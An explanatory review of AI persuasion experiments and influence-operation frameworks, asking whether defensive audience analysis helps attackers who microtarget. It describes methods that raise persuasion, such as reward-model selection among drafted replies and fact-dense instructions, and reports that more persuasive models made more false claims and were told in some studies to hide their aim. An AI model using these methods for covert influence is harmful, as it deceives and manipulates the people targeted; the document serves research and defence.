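# AI persuasion research and whether defensive audience analysis helps microtargeted influence

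## What is measured, and what defensive audience analysis is

AI persuasion research measures how much text from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, changes what people believe or do. A related field studies influence operations, which *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". This definition includes operations that use true messages, and the sender can be a foreign government or a politician targeting fellow citizens.

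Defensive audience analysis tries to identify whom an influence operation is trying to reach and who is likely to believe it. Defenders divide a population into groups, record what each group believes, and estimate how each responds to different messages. This raises a worry, because an attacker would want the same information before starting a campaign. Whether it would help the attacker much is an empirical question, and most of the relevant evidence comes from persuasion experiments.

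### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, and their design is typical. Participants first answered three questions about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. A computer then assigned them to groups at random. Some talked for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for a set position, some read a 200-word message instead, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, participants answered the same three questions again. The persuasive effect is the average final opinion in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

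Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment or from chance. Researchers use the control group to estimate how much answers would have changed anyway, since people often answer a question differently the second time, perhaps because the first time made them think. The opening measurement lets researchers correct for chance differences between the groups, which narrows the margin of error.

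Control groups differ between studies, and this affects what the results mean. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. This "active control" separates the effect of the argument from any effect of spending several minutes talking to a machine.

If people who dislike the argument leave before the final questions, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and their main results held.

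### An example with numbers

Suppose an experiment has two groups of 1,000 people, and average agreement in both groups starts at 40 out of 100.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Control group | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Persuasive effect | | 52 − 42 | 10 pp |

The treatment group moved by 12 percentage points (pp), but it would have moved by 2 pp without any persuasion, so the effect is 10 pp.

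To compare this effect with one from a study that used a different scale, a researcher divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the effect is 10 / 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. But on an issue where opinions are closer together, with a standard deviation of 15, the same ten points become 0.67, although nobody's opinion has changed more. The conversion still allows some comparisons that raw points do not. For example, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares its effect of 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion with 0.45 for AI dialogues about conspiracy beliefs.

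An average effect of 10 pp can arise in different ways, so it does not show how many people switched sides. If everyone moves by ten points, a person at 20 goes to 30 and is still firmly opposed, a person at 70 goes to 80 and was already in favour, and only people who started between 40 and 50 cross the midpoint. The average is the same if nine people in ten do not move and the tenth goes from 0 to 100. Researchers therefore have to count switching separately. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who began as opponents and talked with an AI ended up as supporters, while the average effect of AI on all participants was about 14 pp. The 48% covers only that subgroup and does not subtract the share who switched in a control group.

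Relative figures cause further confusion. If a rewritten message has an effect of 12 pp where the old one had 10, the gain is 2 pp, or 20%. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much bigger. The gains of up to 51% in Hackenburg and colleagues' abstract are relative. What a percentage point represents also depends on the scale. When the 2026 team let participants give away any part of a £1 bonus, one point was one penny.

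All these numbers describe people who took part in the studies. Participants in the 2026 attitude experiments were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. An influence operation has to find people who will listen to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital content varies far more in exposure than in persuasiveness per exposure, so for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than the quality of the argument.

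### Personalization and recipient selection

"Microtargeting" usually covers both personalization, which means changing a message's content to suit its recipient, and recipient selection, which means choosing who receives it.

Suppose the 10 pp average in the invented experiment combines two equally large groups, younger people who move by 15 pp and older people who move by 5 pp. With recipient selection, a campaign sends the same message only to the younger group and gets an average effect of 15 pp. With personalization, it writes to everybody but gives each group its own version, which might move them by 16 pp and 6 pp, one more in each group than the original message.

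Personalization and recipient selection need different experiments. To isolate personalization, researchers keep the recipients the same and randomize whether the model has their data. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in several ways. In the simplest, the model received the participant's opening score and written reasons. In others, the training data or the system for choosing replies also included facts such as age, education and party. To test recipient selection, researchers have to compare how different people respond to the same message, and then check with new people whether they correctly predicted which group would be responsive.

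The 2025 data offer a hint of how much selecting the audience might increase persuasion. In the average condition, participants who had initially disagreed moved by 15.2 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for participants overall. Some of that gap exists because a person who already stands at 90 can rise by only ten points. Opponents are also not always the right people to contact, since a campaign that wants its own supporters to turn out would need to contact those supporters instead.

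### The stages of an influence operation

DISARM, a catalogue of attacker techniques compiled by defenders, is the most widely used description of how influence operations proceed. According to the DISARM Foundation's *Companion Guide to the 2019 'Blue' workshop output* (2024), the project began in 2018, when volunteers saw that the many organisations affected by a disinformation campaign had no common way to describe it. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where defenders share catalogues of known attack methods. A "Red" list covers what attackers do and a "Blue" list covers possible responses. Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, count four phases in the Red list (plan, prepare, execute, assess), sixteen tactics, and more than a hundred techniques. DISARM's users include the European Union's diplomatic service and its cybersecurity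 agency.

DISARM places audience analysis in the planning phase. The table below lists it in its own row and pairs each attacker step with an entry from the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Blue framework*.

| Stage | What an attacker does | One possible response by a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets a desired end state and measurable objectives | Prepares a response plan |
| Audience analysis | Divides the population into groups; looks for divisive issues and existing suspicions | Finds the communities that a campaign is likely to target |
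| Content | Develops narratives, texts, images and credible-looking accounts | Develops a truthful counter-narrative |
| Distribution | Tries content on a small scale, then releases and amplifies it | Removes or slows down networks of automated accounts |
| Assessment | Measures results for use in later plans | Corrupts the data that the operation uses to measure itself |

The DISARM Foundation's page on *TA13 "Target Audience Analysis"* describes how attackers divide a population by place, demographic traits, income or wealth, politics, and psychographic traits, meaning values and ways of making decisions. Its examples cover both halves of microtargeting. An operation against Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, would probably aim at voters over 65, which is recipient selection. An operation that divides people by region may then write localised content, which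 is personalization. The foundation's *DISARM Tactics* puts both under the heading "Microtarget", which covers anything that helps aim content at the audiences already analysed.

Defenders do their own version of much of this analysis. The DISARM Foundation's *Counter C00136* is to find communities that misinformation campaigns are likely to target and send them countermessages or pointers to better information. Both sides also look for "data voids", search terms that return few or poor results, which attackers want to fill with falsehoods and defenders with accurate information. Attackers try to trick people with large followings into spreading their material, while defenders use network analysis to find such people and offer them training.

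Public bodies do this work and describe it as audience analysis. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre for strategic communications, has invited bids for a study of Russian and Chinese narratives. The contractor was to check whether an earlier list of target audiences was still accurate and recommend how to change perceptions that favour false narratives. The European Commission's *Consolidated Overview Audience Segmentation and Message Testing Approaches* (2023) describes the same methods as tools against violent extremism. The U.S. Army's *Influence Process Activity* (2024) is a public manual on target audience analysis for the army's own influence work, which can be defensive or offensive depending on the mission.

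So defenders differ from attackers in purpose and openness, not in method. In its guide, the DISARM Foundation calls countermessaging potentially problematic unless the sender is transparent about it. The Foundation does not endorse the Blue list as it stands, and rates 29 of the list's 140 countermeasures as highly problematic and another 58 as potentially problematic.

DISARM describes what attackers do but doesn't show that it works. According to one entry in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Techniques*, building a story around an audience's existing fears saves an operation resources. That is plausible, but the entry gives no measurement. It is also unknown how often operations analyse their audiences. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues analysed 80 real incidents, but they studied what operations did on social networks and left out the planning phase because it applies to every operation. Outsiders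 can collect the traces left by posts and fake accounts, but a spreadsheet of audience segments usually leaves none. On the Foundation's page on audience analysis, the sections for countermeasures and detection methods are empty. This may reflect the age of the Blue list, which dates from a 2019 workshop and which the Foundation has lacked the money to extend, more than the limits of what defenders could do.

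### Two tests for a defender's tool

That attackers and defenders take the same step does not show that one side's tools help the other. For a defender's tool to help an attacker, two things must be true:

1. The tool gives the attacker something it lacks.
2. That thing raises the persuasive effect of the attacker's campaign or lowers its cost.

A tool can fail either test. Sorting people by age and region gives an attacker nothing new if any advertiser can already buy that. A novel score for how gullible each person is would be useless to the attacker if people with high scores responded like everyone else.

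For the second test, it helps to combine effect and cost in one figure, the cost of moving one person by one percentage point. This is *C* / (*N* × *e*), where *C* is the cost of the campaign, *N* is the number of people who take in its message, and *e* is the average effect on them in percentage points. A hypothetical campaign that spends £10,000, reaches 5,000 people and moves them by 10 pp costs 20p per point. A tool that raises the effect to 11 pp reduces this to about 18p. So does a tool that leaves the effect unchanged but saves £1,000 of analysts' time. A tool that has no influence on persuasion could therefore still pass the test. Recipient selection is less predictable. A list of unusually responsive people might raise the effect to 15 pp, but if it has only 2,500 names and the campaign costs the same, the cost per point rises to about 27p.

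This arithmetic applies to operations that aim to change minds. Goldstein and colleagues also describe operations that try to activate people who already agree, or to distract an audience from an unwelcome story. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. A map of local antagonisms could help with that even if it changed nobody's opinion. For such operations, the effect to measure is attendance or attention.

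The first test depends on what attackers already have. Instructions for audience analysis are public, as the army manual shows, and an operation can buy psychographic data or gather it through its own surveys. Evidence of whether an operation changed opinions is harder to get. Researchers who study influence operations mostly rely on clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues consider poor proxies for influence, and propagandists have trouble separating their own impact from everything else that affects opinion. Intelligence agencies have at times exaggerated their operations' success for bureaucratic gain. A tool that only sorts people into groups may therefore offer a well-funded attacker little, but one that reliably predicted which message would change which group's beliefs would give attackers something they have seldom had.

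## Survey experiments on how persuasive AI conversation is

How much knowing more about the audience could add to a language model's persuasiveness depends partly on how persuasive the model is without that knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from a handful of large experiments run since late 2024. The same few researchers worked on most of these experiments, many of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so the results are less independent of one another than the number of papers suggests.

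### Talking compared with reading

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversation with a 200-word message written by the same model. A message from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved readers by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with it moved people by 2.9 points more. A message from the later GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants took in far more argument than the readers did. Some of the advantage may come from this extra argument rather than from the back-and-forth.

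Earlier, smaller studies had not found this advantage, possibly because a three-point gap is easy to miss in a small sample. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Conversation's advantage over a written message also faded. A month after the first experiment, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 pp, while the effect of reading its message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that more than a third of the conversation's effect survived, but so did about half of the message's effect. The estimates are imprecise, so a real difference of a point or two could remain. Even so, a campaign that wants lasting changes in opinion may get nearly as much from a text that takes a minute to read as from a longer conversation.

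### Bigger models and better-trained ones

The 2025 experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once. The smallest model had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and shifted people's views by 1.2 percentage points. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted them by 11.8 points.

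Between these extremes, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 pp to the effect. To separate size from training method, the researchers gave the same extra training in conversation to a range of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Among these models, a tenfold increase added 1.83 pp, so a fiftyfold increase should add 1.83 × log₁₀(50), or 3.1 pp. Two of Meta's Llama models that differ by about that factor, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, had effects of 5.2 and 8.7 pp, a gap of 3.5 pp.

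Among commercial models, size hardly predicted persuasiveness. Differences in how developers train them, which are undisclosed, seem to matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size, by 3.5 percentage points. Based on the fitted line, achieving that gain through size alone would take more than a hundred times the computing power.

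### Selecting the most persuasive reply

Persuasion post-training is further training, or selection among a model's candidate replies, meant to make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried both kinds. First they trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 pp, which could be chance. The other method left the talking model unchanged and filtered its replies:

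1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations, together with a record of how much each participant's opinion had changed.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuaded the participant would be. A model that scores outputs in this way is called a reward model.
3. In new conversations, the talking model drafted 12 replies at every turn, or 20 in the last experiment.
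4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

With this filter, the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points (pp), which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain was 2.3 pp across the small and large Llama models, but only 0.6 pp for commercial models.

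This may be because drafting more replies helps only slightly, and the gain depends mainly on how much the drafts differ. If the drafts' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the typical draft, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models produce drafts too similar for selection to achieve much. They also think their method understates what selection could do, because the filter chose only among replies that used the same rhetorical strategy.

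The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems from small models and so avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. That is plausible, but the small model in the experiment relied on a filter, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with before-and-after measurements of opinion. The UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive outcomes could help somebody train a persuasion model. A defender's tool that stored such records would hold data that most attackers lack.

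### Claim density and accuracy

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the model one of eight randomly chosen instructions in every persuasive conversation. The average effect was 8.3 pp when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 pp when it was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion were less effective than facts and evidence, and two of them scored below the plain instruction. These were recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing. Giving the model information about the participant, which the next section covers, added less than half a percentage point.

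The researchers attribute these differences largely to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts raised the number from under 10 to more than 25. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, though with so few instructions, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Stronger evidence comes from an analysis of all the experimental conditions together, in which claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among commercial models. However, the experiments did not randomize the number of claims, so something that tends to accompany claims, such as length, could explain part of the association. In the 2026 data, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

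Models that made more claims also made more false ones. A model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted any claim rated above 50 as accurate, a lenient standard that 81% of all claims met.

| What changed | Claims rated accurate, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) told to use facts | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 told to use facts, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
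| GPT-4.5 told to use facts, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The reward model made the Llama models slightly less accurate, by 2.2 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was much more persuasive than its predecessor, was also 12.5 points less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personalization would raise the effect to 15.9 percentage points, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversations with this combination contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

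A model that has to produce many facts probably makes false claims because it runs out of good ones, rather than because falsehoods persuade better than truths. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't help once the total number of claims was held constant. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But lies are apparently no less compelling either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied to them.

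The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may be a weakness of particular models. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. This was only one model, but if others perform similarly, fact-checkers will find fewer errors in the most persuasive AI messages, and an operation that selects true facts to suit its purpose will be harder to catch by looking for errors.

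### AI against human persuaders

If claim density matters this much, AI should have an advantage over people, who type slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the experiments they published in 2026, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026. The 6,923 participants each exchanged messages with an AI or a human without knowing which. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000 in every group but the first:

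| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited online | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

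The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance. The highest individual estimate for a human persuader, a coached debater, was 4.0 pp below the AI average.

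AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the coached debaters' pace and message length. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about a minute and a half, while AI had written 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, AI did exactly as well as the debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 pp either way. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 pp. That is about 0.17 pp per lost claim, less than the 0.3 found in 2025, which is consistent with later claims adding less than earlier ones. Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

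Because the limit changed speed and length together, the experiment can't show which matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim might contribute a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The explanation matters for audience analysis. If a long list works because it contains the right argument for almost everybody, there is little need to find out in advance which argument that is, since a model can write 300 words in a second.

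The researchers also tested whether AI's lead over humans varied with 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, including demographic, political and psychological ones. Only two made a clear difference. The lead was larger among people who had disagreed more at the start and among those who knew less about the issue. Because the tests measured AI's lead rather than its total effect, they do not rule out that some kinds of people are more susceptible to persuasion in general. But they give little reason to expect that psychographic traits can identify people who are especially susceptible to AI.

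The finding that AI was more persuasive than humans applies only to typed conversations between strangers. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, as a real campaigner could, or start writing a message while waiting for a reply. They might do better face to face or among friends.

Older research found no advantage for AI. A 2023 meta-analysis by the communication researchers Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. The analysis covered earlier systems, including AI newscasters and live-chat agents. On behaviour, AI compared better with humans in one-way communication than in two-way exchanges, perhaps because early chat systems could not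 supply a steady stream of relevant facts. Weaker systems may have been about as persuasive as human laypeople. In the 2025 data, open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters moved people by about 5 pp, while laypeople in the later experiments moved them by 4.7 pp.

### Votes

People can agree with a policy statement in a survey without acting on it, so researchers have also measured how people intend to vote and what they do. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before three national elections. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table gives the increase in the share who said they would vote for a candidate after talking with the model that supported that candidate, compared with people who talked with the model that supported the opponent.

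| Election | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris: 3.1 pp | Trump: 2.2 pp |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney: 8.4 pp | Poilievre: 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski: 9.5 pp | Nawrocki: 6.3 pp |

These comparisons had no neutral control group, so each figure combines the effects of two opposing advocates, and the effect of one advocate alone is smaller. In the United States, for example, support for Harris rose by 2.1 pp over a conversation with a model arguing for her. Lin and colleagues still found larger effects on candidate preference than video advertising typically has. The American figures may be the lowest because voters already knew so much about Harris and Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier campaign research that found information sways voters more when they know less about a candidate.

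Facts made the models more persuasive here too, though less consistently. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre model to avoid facts and evidence, its effect, measured as the change during the conversation, fell from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The same instruction made no clear difference to voting intentions for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

The American experiment also measured people's self-reported likelihood of voting. Each model raised this by about 2 points among supporters of the candidate it promoted and had no detectable effect on the opponent's supporters. Candidate preferences changed mostly among people who had initially favoured the opponent.

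### Petitions and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, asylum and pig farming. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. AI conversations averaging seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, the latter equivalent to about 20 extra signatures per 100 participants.

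The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support but increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2 points.

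These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one of about 0.5, and with eight strategies the uncertainty is greater. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The data on who responded give clearer evidence. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This matches the American result on voting and supports the researchers' view that changing minds and prompting action are separate tasks. It also means that the most useful audience data for mobilisation may be just a list of people who already agree.

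Claim density predicts changes of opinion well, but it did not predict petition signatures. A model's score on an attitude test therefore may not show how well it would persuade people to sign a petition or join a street protest.

When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers, they therefore instructed the AI differently, telling it to explain what individual gifts to Save the Children achieve. The fundraisers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for this charity. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21.3p and the fundraisers by 6.6p. AI persuaded somewhat more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy, and the researchers warn that large or regular donations might be different.

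### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 answered the original questions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. When the participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus after four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable influence on what they gave.

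About a seventh of AI's effect on opinions remained after ten months, while a different set of experiments found that more than a third remained after one month. A persuader who needs a result on a particular day, such as a vote or a donation, would do best to hold the conversation shortly before. Someone who wants to change a society's views would have to repeat the conversations, and it is unknown whether their effects add up.

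Participants may report a change of mind because they guess that the researchers want one. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect still visible months later is hard to explain this way, and they are right about the 1.9 pp that remained. The 11 pp that disappeared could be opinions that drifted back or politeness that wore off, and the follow-up doesn't show which. The petitions and donations are better evidence of a real effect, because participants had to give an email address or money.

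### What paid participants can and cannot show

Participants in all the British experiments came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and the researchers removed those who failed a test of attention or engagement. Such a sample is good for comparisons, because a model or instruction that beats another among 20,000 attentive people will probably do so elsewhere. Earlier work found that treatment effects among online survey workers correlate strongly with those in nationally representative samples. The relationship between model size and persuasion also hardly changed when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their 2025 data to match the British population by age, sex and education.

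The absolute size of an effect is much harder to generalize beyond the experiments. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, yet they continued for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But they had already agreed to spend the time, whereas a stranger on social media may scroll past or leave after the first message. These experiments provide the effect *e* in the formula for the cost per point, but not the audience *N*. The field studies of ordinary use discussed later find much smaller effects.

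The experiments also differed in what participants knew about the AI's aim. In the election experiments, they knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the petition experiments, the researchers told the model to hide that aim and afterwards explained to participants what had happened. A covert operation resembles the petition experiments, except that nobody explains it to the people targeted.

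Most of this research covers public policy and uses participants from a few Western countries, a gap that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also identifies. Each participant heard from only one side. In an election, the same voter might talk to chatbots from opposing sides, and the experiments so far give little idea of how much of either chatbot's persuasive effect would remain.

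## Experiments that isolate the effect of personalization

In survey experiments, a language model given no information about the recipient can shift opinions by roughly ten points. Audience data matters only if it makes an already persuasive message more persuasive. Researchers disagree about how much it helps, largely because they compare personalized messages with different baselines.

### How the comparison changes the answer

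Suppose a campaign has two messages and two equally large audiences, with these persuasive effects:

| | Younger people | Older people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 8 pp | 6 pp | 7 pp |
| Message B | 5 pp | 7 pp | 6 pp |

With personalization, the campaign sends message A to younger people and message B to older people, for an average effect of 7.5 pp. Compared with sending each group the wrong message, which averages 5.5 pp, personalization seems to add 2 pp. The gain is 1 pp compared with picking a message at random (6.5 pp), and 0.5 pp compared with sending everybody message A (7 pp). All three gains are correct, but only the last is what a campaign would gain from knowing its audience, because no campaign would mismatch its messages on purpose.

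The gain from personalization is the average effect of sending each group its own best message, minus the average effect of sending everyone the best single message. The gain is zero whenever the same message works best for every group, even if it affects some groups much more than others. In that case, audience data helps only with choosing who receives the message.

The persuader also has to stay the same. If a study compares an AI that personalizes its messages with a human who doesn't, part of the difference comes from the change of persuader.

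### Early studies that found a gain

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants on subjects such as exercise, environmental protection and charitable giving. ChatGPT's personalized messages matched recipients' psychological profiles, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli et al., 2025), and had significantly more influence than unpersonalized ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand et al., 2026). Unpersonalized messages are the right comparison, but the result depends on how good they were, because a bland message is easy to improve on.

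Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political ads to readers' personalities and asked them to rate how persuasive the ads were. In all four studies, matched ads had a small advantage over mismatched ads, the comparison that gives the largest gain in the example above. In a simulation of 100,000 readers, replacing a typical mismatched ad with a matched one moved the ratings of 2,490 more people above the midpoint of the five-point scale. Simchon and colleagues count these people as persuaded and point out that smaller margins have decided elections, but someone who rates an ad as persuasive may still vote as before.

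Three further studies, by a team that included the same researchers, tested pop-up warnings about targeting (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). The warnings did not eliminate the advantage of matching ads, so that advantage does not seem to depend on keeping the targeting secret.

### What the 81.2% figure compares

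The best-known result in favour of personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 900 participants spent ten minutes debating a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against another person or GPT-4. The researchers assigned the sides at random. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

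The paper reports that personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of agreeing more with the opponent by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an increase of 81.2% would turn a 50% chance into one of 64%. The comparison is with human opponents who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in odds compared with a human without personal data | 95% confidence interval |
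|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Dividing the two GPT-4 results (1.812 / 1.219) leaves a 48.7% increase in the odds from the data alone. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give a P value of 0.07 for this difference, which means that a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time if the data made no difference. They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish a benefit from personalization. The original paper had called the difference statistically significant because of a calculation error that gave a P value of 0.04. The estimate is still sizeable, but with about 150 people in each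 GPT-4 group, its interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so it is compatible with both no benefit and more than a doubling of the odds.

Later researchers have nevertheless used 81.2% as the effect of personalization. Dalmiere and colleagues correctly describe the figure as a comparison with humans in their review of earlier work, but they call it the increase "with personalization" when they calculate how many participants their own experiment needs. They convert it to 0.33 standard deviations, whereas the same formula applied to 48.7% gives 0.22.

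The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of these debates, which left little room for facts. Without personal data, it did not clearly outperform ordinary people. Later models that were free to write at length beat even elite debaters. Personal data may help more when the persuader can write only a few sentences.

### Personalized messages against good generic ones

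Several studies have compared personalized messages with generic ones written by the same model. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to readers' actual political and demographic attributes, messages tailored to incorrect attributes, and generic messages. All three kinds were persuasive, but the accurately tailored messages were no more persuasive than the best generic message.

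Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in two American experiments, one on immigration and one on politics in schools. To personalize the message, they gave GPT-4 the reader's age, religion, income, occupation, home town, party and other details. About 310 people read each kind of message in each experiment. The treatments moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the personalized message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one. The researchers could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of half a point.

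The GPT-4 studies tested a model from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, with newer models and enough participants to detect a small gain from personalization. They supplied personal data through the model's instructions, its training conversations or the reward model that chose among its replies. The instructions included only the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The other two methods added nine items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and the importance of the issue.

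Averaged over all three methods, personalization added a statistically significant 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, about five times as much, and required no personal data.

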